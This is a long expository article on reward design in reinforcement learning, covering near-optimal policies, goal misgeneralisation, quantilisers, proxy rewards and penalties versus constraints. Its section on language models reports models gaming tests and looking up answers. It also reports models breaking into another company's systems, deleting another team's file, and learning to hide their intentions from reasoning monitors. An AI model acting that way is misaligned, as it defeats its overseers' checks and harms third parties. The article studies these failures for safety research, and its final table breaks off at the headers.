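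### Making every near-optimal policy acceptable

Since the agent may end up anywhere in the ε-optimal set, the designer could choose the rewards so that the whole set is acceptable. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this problem. The designer lists the acceptable actions in each state, and a policy is acceptable if it takes only those actions in the states it actually visits. She starts from an original reward function R̄, which measures how well the agent does the task, and replaces it with a new one, R. Her problem is to

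minimise ‖R̄ − R‖ − λρ(π, R̄)

for the worst policy π that is ε-optimal under R, subject to the condition that all such policies are acceptable. The first term is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards. It can stand for the price of extra incentives. The second term is the policy's value under the original rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ sets its weight.

In the depot example, treated as a single decision with λ = 0, the original reward is 10 for the short route and 8 for the long route, and only the long route is acceptable. For ε = 0.5, the solution of Banihashem and colleagues lowers the short route's reward to 8.75 and raises the long route's to 9.25. This change has size 1.77, compared with 2.5 for lowering only the short route's reward, to 7.5.

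This works only because Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is deterministic. A robot that tosses a coin between routes worth 9.25 and 8.75 takes the short route half the time, but it is still 0.5-optimal because its average is only 0.25 below the optimum. In a finite environment, a deterministic policy either never takes a forbidden action or takes one with at least some minimum discounted frequency. A large enough penalty lowers the bound on violations below that minimum, so a deterministic policy that meets the bound never takes a forbidden action.

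Finding some suitable reward function is therefore easy whenever an acceptable policy exists, but Banihashem and colleagues prove that keeping the change to the reward function small is hard. Even with λ = 0, it is NP-hard to get within a factor close to √(number of states × number of actions) of the smallest possible change, because there can be exponentially many acceptable policies to steer the agent towards. This difficulty disappears when the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately, as at the depot.

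For the general case they turn to a simpler formulation, in which the designer singles out one acceptable policy and makes every near-optimal policy agree with it wherever it goes. Let Δ be the performance that the best acceptable policy gives up compared with the best policy overall. The size of the reward change plus λ times the lost performance is then at least

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) Δ.

So the more the rules interfere with the task, the higher the cost of enforcing them through the reward. The upper bound on this cost also rises with Δ and with ε, and becomes very large if some policy rarely visits a state.

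This version is still hard to solve exactly, so Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts with the best acceptable policy, forbids one of that policy's actions, and keeps the resulting policy if it improves the objective. They tested it in three small navigation environments, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, the agent must keep away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, the designer fears that someone will hack the action leading to the most valuable goal. In the third, the agent earns reward for walking on grass that the designer wants to preserve. The table gives the objective reached by the local search and by two simpler methods, where lower is better.

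| Environment | Target the best acceptable policy | Target a greedily chosen policy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the hacked-action environment, the local search steered the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10, because this took smaller changes to the rewards. That makes sense if the designer needs to keep the changes small, but a designer who can set the rewards freely has no reason to accept the worse goal. The method also requires a complete model of the environment and a table of states, which limits it to small problems.

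### Near-optimal in training, different afterwards

An agent's shortfall also depends on where one measures it. Suppose the delivery company trains its robot at many depots with the collision penalty of 50, and a sign at each depot marks the long route, which leaves by the left gate at 99% of them. A robot that ignores the sign and always leaves by the left gate takes the short route at 1% of the depots, so its average shortfall is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which few designers would notice. If the company then moves the robot to a city where the long route always leaves by the right gate, the robot will take the short route every time.

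In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something its designer did not intend. In the first demonstrations, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

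In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that this can happen even when the reward is correct. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated negative rewards, scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

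The agent can also cause the change of environment itself. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward for apples and can collect shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to value shields. In longer episodes, they destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they should have been picking apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

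In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) connect these failures to ε. They consider an intended goal and an unintended one, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In most training levels, any policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one, but in a fraction α of the levels the two goals conflict. If α ≤ ε, some ε-optimal policy pursues the unintended goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in most levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this policy, only that training permits it. If training does find it, it can do very badly after deployment, where conflicting levels may be common.

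They minimise the worst shortfall across levels instead of the average. An adversary searches for the levels in which the current policy falls furthest short, and the agent trains on those. In their model the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case shortfall is 0. A policy whose worst-case shortfall is at most ε is therefore ε-optimal in every level and under any mixture of levels.

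Adversarial training brought large but uneven gains in experiments with a mouse in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels taught the mouse to go to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the adversarial methods worked with 1%. The best of them succeeded in all three test environments at every positive fraction tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it was given the exact optimum for each level. With estimated optima, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. These results all depend on the designer being able to generate the rare levels and on the reward being correct in them.

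The reward does not determine which near-optimal policy an agent learns, but the result can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one target and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training could persist through the second. An agent's whole training history therefore helps to predict what it will do in a new environment, at least in simple mazes.

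Agents built on language models can bring such preferences to a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one agent reliably used a key to open a door on the way to its goal, but was also drawn to goal-like objects that served no purpose in the task. One conjectured cause is that its training data associate keys with progress in games.

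### Stopping short on purpose

Some researchers recommend deliberately falling short of the maximum reward, because the highest-scoring policy may exploit something that the designer left out of the reward. The oldest version of this idea is satisficing, which means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of J* − ε accepts exactly the ε-optimal policies, but the rule doesn't determine which one it chooses. With the collision penalty of 50, a delivery robot with a threshold of 7.5 may take the short route every time.

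Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser to remedy this. The designer supplies a base distribution D over actions, for instance how often people take each of them. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by expected reward and draws at random from the top fraction q of D. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property on which the safety argument rests. A quantiliser takes any action a with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

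expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost under D) / q.

Suppose human couriers take the short route on 2% of deliveries and collide on one delivery in 1,000, and the designer has forgotten about collisions and left the rewards at 10 and 8. A 0.1-quantiliser samples from the top tenth of the couriers' choices, which is made up of the 2% on the short route and another 8% on the long one. The robot therefore takes the short route on one delivery in five and collides on one in 100. This is a fifth of the maximiser's rate and ten times the couriers' rate, which is the most the bound allows whether or not the designer knows that collisions are a problem.

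*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and much of the case for quantilisers depends on the answer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, also acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each decision separately, the factor 1/q can apply every time. With q = 0.1, a disastrous sequence of three decisions can become 1,000 times as likely as under D. Choosing among whole policies avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for computing a suitable policy in polynomial time.

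A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach its threshold. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely build one if people rarely would.

Carey shows that the cost bound also depends on what the designer left out of the reward. If the missing part can only make things worse, then for any strategy, some quantiliser has a guarantee at least as good. If it can also make things better without limit, quantilisers have no guarantee. People may then perform well on average only because a few excellent actions make up for some terrible ones, and a quantiliser might discard the excellent actions and keep the terrible ones.

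Carey also tested quantilisers on three games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In all three, agents trained to maximise the given reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, while the quantilisers did better. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Those two included the pinball game, the only one of the three to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

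Limiting optimisation also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as an inefficient way to make an agent safe, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where there is no danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more favourable in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under the conditions they give, a sufficiently capable agent with a faulty, outcome-based reward causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount prevents this and produces valuable results. The two conclusions are compatible, since a limit can be worth having even if it sacrifices a lot of performance. However, the designer would have to know how much to limit the agent.

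*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead lets the agent maximise but makes it averse to untried plans. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. Once it regularly gets high rewards, it avoids untried plans because they could add little reward and might, as far as it knows, lead to −L. If its expected value drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often.

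Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also prove that it will not be the first to do something unprecedented if a short program could recognise the event. These guarantees therefore depend on how good the mentors are, and they do not cover dangers that only a long program could recognise. The agent is also an idealisation, because its predictions come from a mixture of models that no computer can calculate exactly.

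## What happens when the reward is only a proxy for what is wanted?

The delivery robot's original rewards of 10 and 8 left out collisions. A reward function like this is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which would capture everything the designer wants. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where an agent raises its proxy reward in a way that lowers its true reward.

Skalse and colleagues cite the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. They also cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed reward functions for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five. In some such cases, the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then collapses, so a designer who checks only early in training may see nothing wrong.

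### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for a policy's value under the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such policies exist, the two reward functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still be cruder than the true reward, because it may give the same value to policies to which the true reward assigns different values.

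Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The true reward is 1 per room, or [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and writes [1, 1, 0]. If one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it must include at least one more of the attic and bedroom. The kitchen can add at most 1 to the other set's true reward, so the higher-scoring set is never truly worse, and the pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the designer also forgets the bedroom and writes [1, 0, 0], the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but has a true reward of 1 rather than 2.

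Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. If the true rewards are 1 and 1.5 for two rooms and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy scores those two higher.

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can randomise, even [1, 1, 0] is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1.

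Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reason is that value is linear in the visit counts. Start from a policy that takes every action with some positive probability. Small changes to these probabilities can move its visit counts a little way in any direction that the environment allows. Because of linearity, each non-trivial reward function has a single direction in which value rises fastest, and this direction is the same everywhere. Let u be this direction for the true reward and v the one for the proxy, both of length 1. If they differ, then u·v is less than 1. A small step in the direction v − u changes the proxy value in proportion to

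v·(v − u) = 1 − u·v > 0

and the true value in proportion to

u·(v − u) = u·v − 1 < 0.

This step is a reward hack, so the pair can be unhackable only if u = v, in which case the two values always rise and fall together.

Skalse and colleagues show that hackable pairs of policies can occur even among the near-optimal policies that a good learning algorithm would find. For any ε above 0, the policies that are ε-optimal under the proxy include one that nearly always acts optimally but occasionally takes each of the other actions. Small changes to that policy can again go in any direction, so the proof still works. It also works for policies that are almost deterministic.

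The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which may be trivial. If a collision subtracts 50 from the true reward, the delivery robot's short route has a true value of 7.5 and its long route 8, so a robot that fully maximises the flawed proxy loses only 0.5.

For finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies, the result is more favourable. If at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to it. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true rewards into their negatives, along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. The ranking of policies eventually reverses, but any two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward function at the first tie is a suitable proxy. A designer who can't write down the true reward can't use this construction, because it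 starts from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies the proxy undervalues are ones that training would never find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. They still advise against treating a learned reward function as safe to maximise. They suggest using it to produce a policy in a controlled setting and testing that policy before deployment.

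### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a weaker definition that real proxies can meet. They argue that designers usually imagine some typical behaviour and write a reward that tracks their goal for that behaviour. When people drive, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. But when they trained self-driving cars in a traffic simulator to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

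One definition of reward hacking uses a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, as its reference point. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the states the base policy visits and the actions it takes there. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy scores lower on the true reward than the base policy does.

Suppose the delivery robot can also take a third, roundabout route, and a collision has a value of −200 to the designer. The short route's true value is then 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0. Human couriers provide the base policy.

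| Route | Share of couriers' deliveries | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 10 | 0 |
| Long | 49% | 8 | 8 |
| Roundabout | 49% | 6 | 6 |

The correlation over the couriers' deliveries is 0.38, because the proxy is wrong only about a route they rarely take. The couriers' true reward averages 6.86, but a robot that maximises the proxy always takes the short route and gets a true reward of 0, so it is reward hacking.

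Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid this by staying close to the base policy. Let μ be a policy's visit counts, scaled to add up to 1, and μ₀ those of the base policy π₀. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

Scale the values in the same way, and let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

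(J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let D be the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the base policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of D under the new policy to √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

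The designer can't measure the left-hand side, but she can make the right-hand side as large as possible by maximising

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

The second term is a regularisation penalty that keeps the solution close to a reference. This penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

In the courier example, the best policy for this objective takes the long route on about 92% of deliveries and the short route on the other 8%. Its true value is 7.37, compared with 6.86 for the couriers and 0 for the maximiser. The improvement over the couriers is 0.51, more than the 0.28 that the bound guarantees. But the robot takes the short route four times as often as the couriers and collides on about one delivery in 250 instead of one in 1,000. The average still improves because the robot no longer takes the roundabout route. Always taking the long route would be worth 8, but the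 robot cannot work out from the proxy or the couriers' behaviour which of the faster routes is the bad one.

The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues give examples in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side can't rise above zero. In these cases, the method prevents reward hacking but can't guarantee any improvement.

The usual way of training language models on human feedback also penalises departures from a base policy, but that penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions. Small differences in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit counts takes account of the states that the actions lead to.

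Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and in the diabetes simulation it prioritises saving money on insulin. For the language model, a small learned reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward. In the tomato-watering grid, the robot also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

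| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

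Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking every time, and adding the penalty on visit counts always improved on the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, however, the penalty closed only a small part of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

These are results for the best penalty strength in each case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that choosing the strength this way requires the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. They instead look for the policy that does best under the worst reward function with the given correlation. If g is the improvement in the proxy in standard units, the guaranteed improvement in the true reward, also in standard units, is

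r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

For the delivery robot's policy above, this guarantees the full improvement of 0.51. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the resulting policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. They also found that the earlier policies sometimes did things the base policy never does, in which case neither guarantee applies. The cause was a poorly trained network for comparing visit counts, and training it longer reduced the problem. The designer still has to supply r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

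### Treating the reward as evidence

Both methods require the designer to supply a base policy and a correlation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the environment she had in mind when she wrote the reward. Its agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass. She doesn't mention lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

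The rewards in the model are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground.

1. Model the designer. The more true reward a proxy produces in the training environment, the more likely she is to write it. The probability is proportional to exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training), where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards.
2. Work backwards with Bayes' rule. For each possible set of true weights w, multiply its prior probability by the probability that a designer with those weights would have written the observed proxy.
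3. Plan cautiously. Draw a sample of weights from the resulting distribution and choose the behaviour that does best under the worst of them.

The second step is hard to compute because the probability of writing one proxy depends on how well all the alternatives would have worked, and evaluating each alternative requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One considers only a random sample of alternatives. In the other, the agent works out what it would do in training under the proxy, then treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations.

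The third step matters as much as the second. Suppose the delivery robot trained in summer and now finds ice on a path. Training revealed nothing about ice, so the weight on ice keeps its prior distribution, say −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. Ignoring the ice, the path is worth 10, and the way round is worth 8. An agent that maximised expected reward would take the icy path, because it is still worth 10 on average. The cautious agent goes round, because the icy path is worth 0 in the worst case.

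Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In one version, the robot had a feature for each kind of ground. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In a harder version, it received 50 raw measurements per cell and had no feature for lava. In each version, the robot using the method entered lava less often than one that maximised the proxy reward directly. Both robots did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

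A cautious robot also loses reward when something it avoids turns out to be good. If the ice is really worth +10, going round it earns 8 instead of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists the proxy, the set of proxies the designer chose from, and how an agent would behave under each as things the agent has to know. The agent must also give the true reward some prior probability, and the designer's errors must be roughly of the kind the model assumes. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show whether real people make such errors.

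*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes a simpler kind of caution, which gives less weight to rewards where value estimates or human raters disagree. The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where disagreement is greater. That assumption fails if all the raters overlook the same thing, for example by scoring a delivery only on its speed.

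### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code. Code from an honest attempt tends to work if it passes, but a model can also pass by altering the tests or finding the answers. Most published rates of this behaviour come from evaluations after training, so they measure how often a model games an evaluation's score, which may differ from how often it exploited its reward in training.

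Some experiments make honest success practically impossible. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

On ordinary tasks, the evaluator has to read what the model did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. The survey also cites a study by the coding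 company Cursor, in which an auditing model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard coding benchmark and judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones.

Hacking on this scale makes the scores hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

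More capable models don't always hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study he cites found the opposite.

Some of the newest models cheat much less on at least one test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad and includes overstepping boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared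 storage deleted a file that another team was using.

Such rates depend heavily on the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran the same two Claude models on another benchmark, where they cheated in about 10% and 30% of runs. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative, but it suggests that a low rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

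Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. Rogero reproduces 2025 figures from METR in which the original prompt led to hacking in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates for coding and computer-use tasks with no honest solution. With a warning, Mythos Preview hacked less on both, but the earlier Opus 4.6 hacked less on coding and more on computer use.

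| Task and model | Hacking rate, no warning | Hacking rate, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Developers can also make tests harder to exploit, and Rogero's sources generally agree that this reduces hacking. But models often look for another way to cheat. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried others. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking.

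Hacks that succeed during training earn reward, so the model becomes more likely to repeat them. Anthropic found that models which learned to hack in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. It had some success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model then learns to hack as a way of following instructions, which seems to keep hacking from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it.

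Monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch many hacks. In one benchmark, the reasoning contained an explicit justification in 72% of hacking episodes. But subtracting reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm makes the monitor part of the proxy, and OpenAI researchers found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions and continue hacking.

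## Is an explicit constraint more than a large penalty?

The delivery robot's designer can penalise collisions or limit them. If a large enough penalty always produced the same behaviour as a limit, the two would differ only in notation.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

Let q be the probability of a collision on the short route and c the penalty. The short route is then worth 10 − qc, and the long route is worth more once c exceeds 2/q. This threshold is 40 for q = 0.05 and 2,000 for q = 0.001. To set a penalty that keeps the robot off the short route, a designer therefore has to know how likely a collision is.

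The designer doesn't need to know how often collisions happen if she knows what one costs her. If a collision costs her 50, she can set c = 50 and let the robot learn how often they happen. At q = 0.001, the robot will correctly take the short route, because collisions there cost her an average of only 0.05 per delivery. This is the best argument for penalties, but it doesn't help a designer who wants no collisions at all.

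For her, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that some finite penalty is enough under the following assumptions.

- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The designer has marked some states as failures, and a run that reaches one pays the penalty and is over.
- Every run starts in a viable state, which is a state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever.
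- From any state that is not viable, failure follows within T steps, whatever the agent does.

A car that is going too fast to stop before a wall has not failed yet, but it is no longer viable. The penalty has to be large enough to keep the agent from ever entering such a state. Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that leaves the viable states can collect at most r_max per step until it fails, and the penalty it then pays shrinks through discounting by a factor of γᵀ at worst. An agent that stays can count on at least r_min now and V_min afterwards, where V_min is the lowest value, over all viable states, of the best policy that never fails. Staying is always better if

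r_max + γ [r_max (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀc] < r_min + γV_min,

and solving for c gives

c > [r_max (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and V_min = 0, a penalty of 23 is enough for T = 10. For T = 50 the formula gives about 2,150, because discounting greatly reduces the weight of a penalty 50 steps away. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain.

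In theory, any penalty above the threshold works equally well. An optimal agent that starts in a viable state never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and the penalty's size doesn't affect which safe policy is best. During training, however, the agent does fail, and Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, so it is still worth looking for the smallest penalty that works.

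That smallest penalty is often impossible to compute. The designer would have to know which states are viable and how long failure can take, and to find V_min she would have to solve the constrained problem that the penalty was supposed to replace. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) avoids V_min by using the worst conceivable safe future, r_min at every step. If the agent pays C at every step after a failure, and an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, then it is enough that

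C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

This is easier to calculate, but the designer still needs H.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the target at any speed, which makes learning easier, the required penalty was 111. With a reward function that discouraged high speed and use of the thruster, it was 136. A designer who adjusts the task reward may therefore have to adjust the safety penalty as well.

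When chance plays a part, there may be no policy that is certain to avoid failure. *ROSARL* then looks for a penalty that makes the agent minimise the probability of failure. Let D be the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish a run, and let C now stand for the environment's controllability, roughly the smallest difference in safety between two policies. The reward on reaching an unsafe state should be below

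(r_min − r_max) D/C.

If a collision ended the delivery, this would give (8 − 10) × 1/0.05 = −40. The theorem's further claim that any higher reward makes the optimal policy unsafe is too strong. At −35 the short route is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 35 = 7.75, so the robot still takes the long route. More seriously, C is zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so a second collision-free route would make the formula useless.

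*ROSARL* therefore recommends estimating the penalty instead of calculating it from the formula. The agent keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the gap between them as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe but not the size of the penalty. However, the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn from the penalty.

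### Constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the designer supplies a reward function, a cost function C(s, a) and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose expected discounted total cost is at most d. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

If the designer knows the environment, she can solve this problem by linear programming, because both value and cost are linear in the visit counts F(s, a). The program is to

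maximise Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

subject to Σ C(s, a) F(s, a) ≤ d, with every F(s, a) at least 0, and, for each state s,

Σₐ F(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ F(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

Here start(s) is 1 for the start state and 0 for the others, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. The last condition makes the number of visits to each state equal the number of arrivals, so that some policy can produce the counts. Dividing F(s, a) by the total count for s gives that policy's probability of taking a in s.

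Suppose the delivery robot may have at most 0.02 expected collisions per delivery. If it takes the short route with probability p, it has 0.05p expected collisions, so p can be at most 0.4. The value is 8 + 2p, so the best policy takes the short route on 40% of deliveries and has a value of 8.8.

A change in the danger affects the robot's best behaviour differently under the limit than under the penalty. The following table gives that behaviour for four values of q, first with a penalty of 50 per collision and then with a limit of 0.02.

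| Probability of a collision on the short route | Penalty: share of short routes | Penalty: collisions per 1,000 deliveries | Limit: share of short routes | Limit: collisions per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
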